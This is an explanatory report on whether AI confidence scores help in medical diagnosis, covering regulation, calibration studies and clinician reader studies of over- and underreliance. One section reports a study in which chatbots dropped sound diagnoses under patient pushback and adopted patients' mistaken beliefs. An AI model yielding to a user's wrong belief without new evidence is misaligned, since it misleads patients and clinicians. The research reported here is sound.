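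A large training set doesn't satisfy these recommendations by itself. In another FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA still considers it a device because doctors can't see exactly what information it used, whether the developers validated it on independent data, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

The 2026 guidance also makes it easier to leave out alternatives. The FDA's 2022 version required software to list options to escape device regulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency now won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. A tool may therefore show one diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". The change has a good reason,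 since the old approach pushed developers to list options that made no clinical sense. But Covington notes that the FDA hasn't defined when a single recommendation is appropriate. Developers will have to choose another cut-off, and doctors may never see the diagnoses that fall below it.

Software that analyses medical images, supports urgent decisions or is intended for patients still counts as a medical device. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the FDA notice, the guidance covers what developers should submit when they seek to market a device. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports that it also addresses transparency and bias. The guidance still appears to be a draft, and the FDA has put it on the "B-list" of guidance it plans to finalise, which has lower priority than the A-list.

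The rules for language-model assistants are even less settled. Covington points out that the 2026 decision-support guidance doesn't address medical chatbots for clinicians. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

A separate US rule covers electronic health record systems. Since January 2025, it has required developers seeking federal certification to let users look up information about the predictive tools they supply, including the intended use, validation process and performance measures. This information describes the model as a whole. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement, often known as the "model card" rule.

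The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 13 requires their developers to state in the instructions for use the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Overall sensitivity and specificity could satisfy the accuracy requirement. Article 14 requires developers to design the system to help the people overseeing it stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly and override it when necessary. These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028.

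## Whether the confidence that AI states is accurate

Showing a confidence score can help only if the score helps predict whether the answer is right. Researchers who compared scores with known diagnoses have found that language models' stated confidence is usually too high and often barely differs between right and wrong answers. Classifiers built for one task tend to give more accurate probabilities on data like their training data, but those probabilities can be badly wrong at another hospital.

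### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration compares stated confidence with the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. A tool can have either without the other. Suppose two tools diagnose the same 100 patients and each gets 70 right:

| Tool | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| B | 95% | 60 | 60 |
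| B | 90% | 40 | 10 |

Tool A is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Tool B is badly overconfident, since only 10 of the 40 answers it scores at 90% are right. But those 40 include all 30 of its errors, so a doctor who knew this could catch every mistake by checking those 40.

Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group between confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Tool A has an error of 0. Tool B's gaps are 5 percentage points for 60 answers and 65 points for 40, so its error is 29 points. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Tool A's AUROC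 is 50%, no better than chance, and tool B's is 93%.

Tool B is also easier to repair. Its developers could change "90%" to "25%" and leave the other score roughly where it is, and the tool would then do well on both measures. Relabelling can't help tool A, because it gives every case the same score.

### Confidence on medical images

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, tested two small language models that accept images on three sets of multiple-choice questions about medical images. They then trained the models to state their confidence more accurately. The training used versions of each question with either its image or a black square, and with either the original wrong options or substitutes. The models attempted each version ten times, and the training pushed their stated confidence towards the share of attempts that were right.

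The results for one model, MedGemma-4B, were:

| Question set | Accuracy before training | Calibration error, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 71% | 15 → 18 points | 63% → 93% |
| PMC-VQA | 46% | 45 → 10 points | 53% → 64% |
| MedXpertQA | 24% | 66 → 18 points | 49% → 51% |

On the easiest set, which supplied the training questions, training made calibration slightly worse but confidence far better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on that set also rose by 10 points. A rival method, SteerConf, cut the calibration error there to 5 points, but its AUROC was only 69%. Its scores clustered near the model's average accuracy, much like tool A's. On the hardest set, training removed most of the calibration error but left the scores useless for finding mistakes, so a developer who reported only calibration would have made the training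 look successful.

These models are much smaller than the leading ones, which may do better, but it isn't clear that larger size is enough. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tested three models on patients' own photos. Across 318 cases, the models' confidence in their top diagnosis averaged between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 and hardly varied from case to case. A clinic that referred only low-confidence cases to a person would therefore miss the ones that dermatologists found uncertain. The benchmark compared the models' answers with three dermatologists' lists of diagnoses, so it measured agreement with doctors, who may also have been wrong.

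### Local failures and unstable answers

A model can be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident in one kind of case. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was slightly underconfident overall. In most conditions it got every case right, typically with 75–85% confidence. But when moderate signs of Alzheimer-type dementia came with conflicting information, it was right in only 4 of 9 trials, with an average confidence of 73%. Its confidence averaged 70% when it was wrong and 76% when it was right, a difference too small to be much use. Nine trials are too few to estimate the error rate well, but the errors occurred where dementia and depression are hard to tell apart, which is where a doctor might most want help.

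Training can make a model's stated confidence more informative. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) describes a diagnostic model trained to present its reasoning as a structured argument with low, medium or high confidence. In 250 answers to 50 cases, its high-confidence diagnoses were right 82% of the time. Confident errors made up 3.1% of all its answers, compared with 17.4% for a model trained more simply on the same output format. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and a doctor might expect "high confidence" diagnoses to be right more than 82% of the time.

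Chatbots also change their answers easily, so the confidence they state applies only to their answer at that moment. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) had nine language models diagnose simulated patients who then pushed back without mentioning new symptoms. The models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, and in 23.2% they adopted the patient's mistaken belief. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna were the least likely to adopt the patient's belief, but Luna still changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations where the patient suggested a plausible but wrong one. Some changes may have corrected an initial mistake, but a well-founded probability shouldn't have changed without new information about the patient.

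### Words and internal uncertainty

A language model may contain signs of uncertainty that don't appear in its wording. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) compared internal confidence with wording in models that write out their reasoning before answering. They had another language model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and its ratings agreed closely with people's. They estimated internal confidence from the probabilities the reasoning model assigned to its text, its internal calculations, and how often it reached the same next step when restarted ten times from the same point.

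The wording didn't reliably match any of these estimates. Training models to reason didn't fix this, and prompts that had improved the wording of other models mostly failed. The tests covered seven models and five question sets on subjects such as mathematics, science and law, but no set was devoted to medicine.

There is a further problem, which the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 illustrate:

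| Question set | Accuracy | Decisiveness of wording | Internal confidence (three estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning | 76% | 0.67 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Expert exam | 6% | 0.68 | 0.65–0.73 |

Both the model's wording and the estimates of its internal confidence were as decisive at 6% accuracy as at 76%, so a user would have had no warning even if the wording had matched the internal confidence perfectly. The estimates cover every step of the reasoning, not just the final answer, so they may understate what the model could reveal about the answer itself. They also varied, ranging from 0.61 to 0.82 on the same exam for a larger model, QwQ-32B.

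Models also seem to be more confident in their own answers than in the user's, according to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). For some wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave them and as high as 60% when the model did. Developers might therefore get more accurate confidence scores by having a model assess its answer as if it were someone else's, but they would need to test this on medical cases.

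### A conversational AI in a primary care clinic

Most of this research uses exam questions or written cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's chatbot AMIE with real patients. AMIE took histories by text from 100 adults before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic and suggested possible diagnoses. Doctors later established a final diagnosis for 98 of them by reviewing eight weeks of records. AMIE's top suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 55 of the 98 (56%), and its first seven included it for 88 (90%).

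During each conversation, AMIE kept an internal list of diagnoses with a probability for each. Neither its confidence in the top diagnosis nor the entropy of the list was associated with accuracy. Entropy is low when one diagnosis has nearly all the probability and high when several are about equally likely. As the conversations went on, confidence rose and entropy fell whether or not AMIE ended up with the right top diagnosis, but accuracy improved only when it did.

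This is the most direct evidence about a chatbot in ordinary care, but it is limited. The analysis was exploratory, and 98 patients may be too few to detect a modest relationship. A diagnostic test confirmed only 46 of the final diagnoses, so some of the AMIE diagnoses counted as errors may have been correct. The chatbot also ran on Gemini 2.5, which is no longer a leading model. Brodeur and colleagues note that studies of doctors have also found no relationship between confidence and accuracy. Even so, a clinic shouldn't use such scores to decide which patients need a closer look unless new testing shows that they work. The list of seven diagnoses seems safer to show than a percentage beside the top one.

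### Guessing on general knowledge

A model can also express uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, which tests general factual knowledge, not diagnosis. The test's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The firm's October 2026 article on Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

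Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one guesses on 59% of the remaining 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, or 28% of all its answers. If the other guesses on 4%, it gives about 2 wrong answers, or 3% of all its answers. A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the test, after Claude Fable 5.2. These rates may not carry over to diagnosis, where a patient needs some plan even when nobody knows the answer.

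### How often prediction sets keep the true diagnosis

*Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (Hu, Tripodi and colleagues, 2026) tested prediction sets on tissue images and gene activity from patients with breast or lung cancer. When a model's top answer was wrong, the 90% prediction set contained the right answer 79.7% of the time.

| Task | Options | Average set size | Top answer right | Errors with the right answer in the set |
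|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, genetic marker | 3 | 2.0 | 60% | 76% |
| Breast cancer, subtype | 4 | 2.0 | 64% | 73% |
| Lung cancer, biopsy site | 3 | 2.6 | 46% | 87% |
| Lung cancer, tumour site | 3 | 2.5 | 44% | 85% |

The 79.7% is less impressive than it sounds. If a set always includes the top answer, the share of errors it rescues is

(coverage − accuracy) ÷ (1 − accuracy)

If a model has 90% coverage and 60% accuracy, its sets include the correct answer in 30 of every 40 cases it gets wrong, a rescue rate of 75%. A much better model, with 89% accuracy, would rescue only 1 in 11 of its errors at the same coverage. The lung models have the highest rescue rates because they are often wrong and their sets usually contain two or all three of the options. The study does show that average coverage was at least 90% on all four tasks, as intended.

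A longer list can still prevent a mistake. For one patient, a model assigned a probability of 36.8% to HER2-low breast cancer, which has low levels of the protein HER2, and 36.4% to the true subtype, HER2-negative. The top answer would have wrongly suggested that the patient was eligible for a drug for HER2-low cancer. The list contained both subtypes and "indeterminate", which would have shown the doctor that the HER2 result needed further testing.

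### Too few severe cases for a 1% guarantee

The diagnoses that matter most are often too rare for developers to guarantee a low error rate. In November 2026, Li and Yu tried to certify that their method would recommend a harmful action in no more than 1% of severe cases, but they couldn't do so on any of three medical image collections.

Even a perfect record needs many cases behind it. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* severe cases would be 0.99^*n*. This falls below 5% only at 299 cases. Correcting for the many versions and groups that Li and Yu tested raises the number further:

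| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for 1%, with no errors | Needed for 5%, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retinas | 65 | 918 | 180 |

The chest X-ray and skin systems passed at 5%. The retina system made no errors in its 65 severe cases, but after correction for multiple tests, that result was still compatible with an error rate of 13%.

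A tool that fails certification isn't necessarily dangerous. On separate test images, the observed rates of harmful action were 0.5% for chest X-rays and 0.9% for skin lesions. Developers can also choose one version in advance, which would have lowered the number of cases needed for chest X-rays to 459. But if 5% of a hospital's scans showed a severe condition, finding 1,233 such cases would require about 25,000 scans with known diagnoses. A displayed claim that the severe-error rate is below 1% therefore deserves scepticism unless the developers state how many severe cases they tested.

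### Another hospital, patient group or year

Calibration depends on the patients as well as the model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a sepsis model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. Suppose the model gives a patient a 30% risk, or odds of 3 to 7. The baseline odds of sepsis are 1 to 9 at the first hospital and 1 to 4 at the second, which is 2.25 times as high. Multiplying the patient's odds by 2.25 gives a risk of 49% at the second hospital. The model still ranks patients in the same order, so its discrimination can look fine even when its percentages are far too low.

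That correction works only if the model's input data follow the same pattern at both hospitals, both for patients with sepsis and for patients without it. If one hospital uses a different blood test or records symptoms differently, the relationship between the data and the disease changes too. Both kinds of change can also happen over time at a single hospital. The 2025 review cites a study of seven models for acute kidney injury over nine years, in which discrimination stayed stable but calibration worsened.

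*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) shows that good results on one dataset may not reveal how badly calibrated a model will be on another. Five models for chronic kidney disease separated patients with and without the disease perfectly on a public dataset, and recalibration reduced their calibration error there to almost zero. On patients from a different dataset, all five were badly miscalibrated. Their prediction sets contained the right answer at least 96.7% of the time on the original data, but only 21–25% of the time on the new data. This was a deliberate stress test on 100 patients, with different prevalence and some of the models' inputs missing, so a typical move between hospitals should cause less miscalibration.

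The effect can also be small. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) found that a UK model of cardiovascular risk increasingly but only slightly overestimated risk in later years, as the disease became less common.

A tool can be calibrated for a hospital's patients overall but wrong for some groups of them. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated 15% score, patients with one symptom had a 45% risk. An overall calibration check would also miss a similar gap between, for example, younger and older patients.

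To recalibrate a tool, a hospital needs recent patients of its own whose diagnoses were established without the tool. If doctors order a definitive test only for the patients it flags, the cases it misses will count as healthy, and recalibration will make low scores look safer than they are. The hospital also needs enough patients at each level of risk. Checking a 20% score to within 5 points either way takes about 250 patients with scores near 20%, and as many again for each group the hospital checks separately. If only prevalence has changed, a single adjustment may be enough and needs less data. A more flexible correction can fix more kinds of error, but it needs more patients and can fit chance patterns in a small sample.

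Recalibration can also go out of date. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) notes that doctors may change their behaviour in response to a tool, which can change how well its predictions match outcomes. It recommends tracking calibration over time and reporting how long and how badly it fails. A hospital that does this could stop showing the percentage when it is no longer reliable, even if the tool's ranking of patients is still useful.

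## Reader studies in which the AI is wrong

Before testing whether a confidence display stops clinicians from following bad advice, researchers need to know how often clinicians follow it without one. They usually measure this with a reader study, in which clinicians judge past or invented cases with known answers. Some of the AI advice is wrong, either because the researchers altered it or because a real tool made the mistake.

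The measured effect of wrong advice depends on the comparison. Suppose readers are right 70% of the time alone, 80% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 30 percentage points compared with working alone. But if nobody in the study works alone, wrong advice can only be compared with correct advice, and the drop appears to be 40 points.

### False suggestions and false alarms

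In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

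Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so these drops combine the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones. The overall harm also depends on how often a tool is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the inexperienced group's average would be about 62%. With 5% wrong, it would be about 77%. If these radiologists would have scored 70% alone, a tool that was wrong less than about 16% of the time would help them on balance. This assumes that they would treat a more reliable tool the same way, but they might check it less. Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output to reduce the bias, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

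In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with commercial software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had flagged something harmless, such as a loop in a blood vessel. The three inexperienced readers rated these spots as certainly not an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

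A flag should make a reader somewhat more suspicious, so moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" isn't necessarily a mistake. The effect on follow-up is more worrying, because the inexperienced readers recommended an MRI for 21 of the false alarms with the software and 9 without it. But the software also raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. Kim and colleagues told all the readers to look at the flags before the original images, which may have increased the flags' influence.

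### A correct score with the wrong plan

Wrong advice can affect what a doctor does even when it doesn't change their assessment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, described in text without images. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. For every case, some residents saw a suitable estimate and others saw one that differed from it by 33 to 80 percentage points.

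Residents in their first three years chose the right management plan 77.3% of the time with a suitable estimate and 45.3% with a wrong one. For cancers, the figures were 92% and 48%. Residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation were hardly affected.

When the estimate was wrong, residents still put 93 of 150 cases in the right BI-RADS group. In 19.4% of those evaluations, or about 18, they chose a plan that fitted the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong score but chose the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. A hospital that audited only the scores would miss some of the harm. Some of the 18 may have been ordinary mistakes, though, since residents chose the wrong plan in 16% of cases even when the estimate was suitable. Each resident saw only one version of a case, so we can't tell which plan they would have chosen otherwise.

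On a five-point scale, the residents' median confidence in the AI estimate was 4 when the estimate was suitable and 2 when it was wrong. Many apparently noticed a problem, but some followed the estimate anyway.

All three studies found less experienced readers more vulnerable:

| Study and measure | Comparison | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: right BI-RADS category | Correct advice → wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
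| Kim and colleagues: harmless spot confidently dismissed | No advice → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: right management plan | Correct advice → wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |

The last two studies had small groups, and the most experienced readers were senior residents in one and specialist neuroradiologists in the other. The mammography result suggests that experience alone is not enough protection, because even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

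### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. The trial randomised 44 doctors to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted ChatGPT during the six invented cases, according to NEJM Clinician. A newsletter by Patel reports that the group given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 14 percentage points lower.

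Patel attributes the drop to "AI exposure", but both groups had access to ChatGPT. The trial therefore measured how much worse doctors did with bad advice than with good advice. If the errors affected only the 70% who looked at the suggestions, the average drop among them would have been about 20 points. The course didn't fully protect doctors from bad advice. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

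Evidence is mixed on whether doctors catch more errors when they can see the basis for an AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

Citations can also mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer written questions alone, then again after seeing a language model's answer and sources. The model's errors occurred naturally. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and the model was wrong. Doctors kept their right answer in 23 of the 25 of these decisions where they thought no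 source supported the wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The researchers didn't assign the supportive sources at random, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a doctor who finds an answer convincing may judge its sources more generously. Still, doctors were most likely to give up a correct answer when they had looked at the evidence and thought it supported the model's answer.

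Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, report overreliance and aversion side by side. They compared OpenAI's o3 model with and without access to tools such as literature search, along with the older GPT-4o. Three physicians divided 315 cases between them and ranked the three answers to each by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted first place as trust:

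| Model | Wrong answers ranked first ("overreliance") | Right answers not ranked first ("aversion") |
|---|---|---|
| o3 with tools | 23.9% | 4.6% |
| o3 without tools | 27.4% | 52.9% |

These figures mostly reflect the ranking method, not rates of reliance. The physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong, so random ranking would have produced 33% "overreliance". A right answer could also come second because another model had given the same answer and explained it better, which may account for much of the 52.9%. The physicians didn't have to diagnose the cases or act on the advice, so the study is better evidence of which answers they preferred than of what they would do.

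### Correct advice that doctors reject

Underreliance is easy to overlook, because a doctor who rejects correct advice often makes the same mistake they would have made alone. It was the main problem in the study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues. Chanda and colleagues measured the same two behaviours and found a different balance:

| Study | Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | Kept a right answer despite wrong advice |
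|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues (skin images) | 139 of 1,384 (10%) | 487 of 569 (86%) |
| Chanda and colleagues (written questions) | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The tasks may explain much of the gap. A dermatologist who sees a harmless mole has little reason to change their mind when a program calls it malignant, but a written answer with sources gives a doctor something to check. The doctors who were more open to correction were also more easily misled when the AI was wrong.

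Clinicians in the same study can accept wrong AI output and reject correct output. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists examine 115 biopsy slides from the larynx, with and without an AI tool. They found 83% of invasive cancers without the tool and 89% with it, but still missed the cancer in 35 of 312 readings with the tool. In 19 of those, the tool was wrong too. The pathologist had found the cancer without the tool in only 5 of the 19, so the other 14 were probably hard cases rather than overreliance. In another 15 readings, the tool correctly identified the cancer but the pathologist chose a less serious diagnosis.

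By this count, underreliance led to more wrong diagnoses than overreliance, though the paper emphasises overreliance. The tool also displayed its confidence, which was low for all the slides involved in the 19 shared errors and usually high for the 15 correct answers that the pathologists rejected.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that outperforms them. In a randomised trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have dismissed good advice, and others may have missed it by asking poor questions. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, AI improved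 doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with it still weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

### Why better predictions didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of underreliance. In it, 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with or without AI probabilities and the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own estimates closer to them, but their accuracy didn't improve on average. The clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could make good use of information that the AI lacked.

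The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source of evidence:

log odds after seeing the AI = 0.26 × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + 0.88 × log odds from their own reading

Suppose a radiologist's own reading suggests a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives an output that appears nine times as often in patients with the disease as in those without it. If the two pieces of evidence were independent and each had a weight of 1, the odds would become 9 to 4, or a 69% chance. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's estimate rises to only 34%.

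Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own readings, although both were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting alone can't explain why the predictions sometimes made radiologists perform worse, because someone who only underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction.

Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients. A radiologist sees an obvious shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI says 30%. If the AI usually gives 70% for patients with such an obvious shadow, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to lower the estimate. A radiologist who compares the 30% only with the 10% average will see it as support for the diagnosis and raise the estimate instead. In the experiment, AI predictions helped when they were close to zero and did harm when they were in the uncertain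 middle range, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

Distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause. The radiologists saw 50 example cases and information about the AI's accuracy beforehand, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own judgment properly. That advice may not apply to newer tools, since the experiment used a classifier from 2019. The researchers also judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

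Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which experience didn't predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Beginners could still be more vulnerable to wrong advice, because they may also gain more from correct advice. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers were more vulnerable to wrong advice and also gained more from correct advice.

### Reader studies and everyday care

Researchers include many errors so they can measure how readers respond. Advice was wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main part of one experiment and for half of the evaluations in the resident study. Frequent errors may put readers on guard, which would make overreliance look smaller than it is. But readers have only an hour or two to learn a new tool's weaknesses, which could have the opposite effect. Error rates can also be high in practice. At the Danish hospital that tested RAPID ICH, 79% of the tool's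 flags were false alarms, and radiologists who saw that every day might start to ignore the flags.

Disease is often much more common in these studies than in practice. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, while ordinary screening finds roughly 5 cancers per 1,000 women. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the cases has more reason to believe the AI when it flags a mammogram.

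Readers also know that they are being assessed and that no patient will be harmed, so they might take more or less care than usual. In the chest X-ray experiment, bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference, and the radiologists were about as accurate as those who had originally read the scans, which suggests normal effort. But a bonus doesn't reproduce the fear of missing a cancer. Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up an AI finding they doubted. Written cases also leave out the conversation with the patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from fixed descriptions, which don't let a doctor test doubtful advice by asking the patient another question.

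*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patient care in which automated heart-tracing reports wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment. This is a serious problem, though the acceptance rate was much lower than in the mammography experiment.

AI can also help overall despite such errors. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Some radiologists in the trial may well have followed wrong advice, but not often enough to cancel the benefit.

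## Experiments that show clinicians the AI's confidence

Dratsch's proposal to show radiologists a probability with each AI suggestion assumes that they would check the doubtful suggestions more carefully. Few researchers have tested this with clinicians. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research up to May 2025 and found 45 studies of what makes AI advice more or less effective, each with at least 30 clinicians. Nineteen tested explanations of the AI's advice, but only two tested showing how certain the AI was. Most of the other experiments are smaller, and some had only 5 or 10 participants.

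### When a confidence score can help

Suppose a tool reads 100 scans and gets 80 right. It gives 60 of them a high confidence score and is right on 57. It gives the other 40 a low score and is right on 23. A clinician who always follows the tool gets 80 right, but one who follows it only when the score is high and reads the other 40 scans unaided, with 75% accuracy, gets 57 + 30 = 87 right.

The gain over always following the tool is:

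extra right answers = low-confidence cases × share in which the clinician acts on the score × (clinician's accuracy − tool's accuracy in those cases)

Here that is 40 × 1 × (0.75 − 0.575) = 7. The formula contains three conditions for a display to help:

- The score has to be informative. If the tool were right on 80% of the low-confidence scans too, the same clinician would lose 2 right answers by overriding it.
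- The clinician has to do better than the tool on the low-confidence cases. At 50% accuracy, the clinician would get 3 fewer right than by following the tool.
- The clinician has to notice the score and act on it. Acting on half of the low scores would halve the gain.

A confidence score could also help clinicians who tend to ignore AI, like many of the dermatologists Küper and colleagues studied. For these clinicians, high scores matter more than low ones. If a clinician working alone would get 51 of the 60 high-confidence scans right, following the tool on those scans would add 6 right answers.

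### How clinicians react to high and low scores

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 US clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Everyone went through five stages in the same order, with 10 images in each:

1. No AI.
2. The AI's diagnosis.
3. The diagnosis and a probability for each of the three options.
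4. The same, with the suspected tumour marked on the image.
5. The same, with the marked area divided into parts of high and low confidence.

The tool was 81% accurate overall. The researchers called its confidence low when the highest probability was under 90%. Compared with stage 2, which had no scores, clinicians trusted low-confidence suggestions slightly less (by 0.16 points on a five-point scale), agreed with them less (by 0.19 points) and took longer to decide. High confidence made no significant difference to trust or agreement, although the paper's abstract reports that it "substantially increased trust".

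The scores may not have caused even these small changes. A tool tends to give low scores to difficult images, and a clinician would probably hesitate over those images even if the score were hidden. Stage 2 mixed easy and difficult images, and the researchers didn't record the tool's confidence in that stage. If they had, they could have compared low-confidence images with and without the score shown.

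The fixed order adds to the problem because, by stage 3, the clinicians had already read 20 images and seen 10 of the tool's suggestions, so they had more practice and were perhaps more tired. Stages 4 and 5 also showed a marked tumour alongside the probabilities. Any change after stage 2 could come from practice, fatigue, different images, the markings or the scores. Giving each clinician the stages in a random order would have spread the effects of practice and fatigue evenly across the displays.

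Rezaeian and colleagues also report that accuracy was lower when the AI's confidence was high, which they attribute to overreliance. This drop was 1.5 percentage points and statistically significant, while the drop with low confidence was 8.7 points but not significant. Both results can be right only if the estimate for low confidence was about 30 times less precise than the one for high confidence. The two estimates were about equally precise for trust, agreement and time, so the paper may have swapped two numbers. If it swapped the significance levels, accuracy dropped significantly on the low-confidence images, as one would expect if those images were harder. If it swapped the sizes of the drops, the drop with high confidence was much larger than reported. The result as reported is therefore poor evidence of overreliance.

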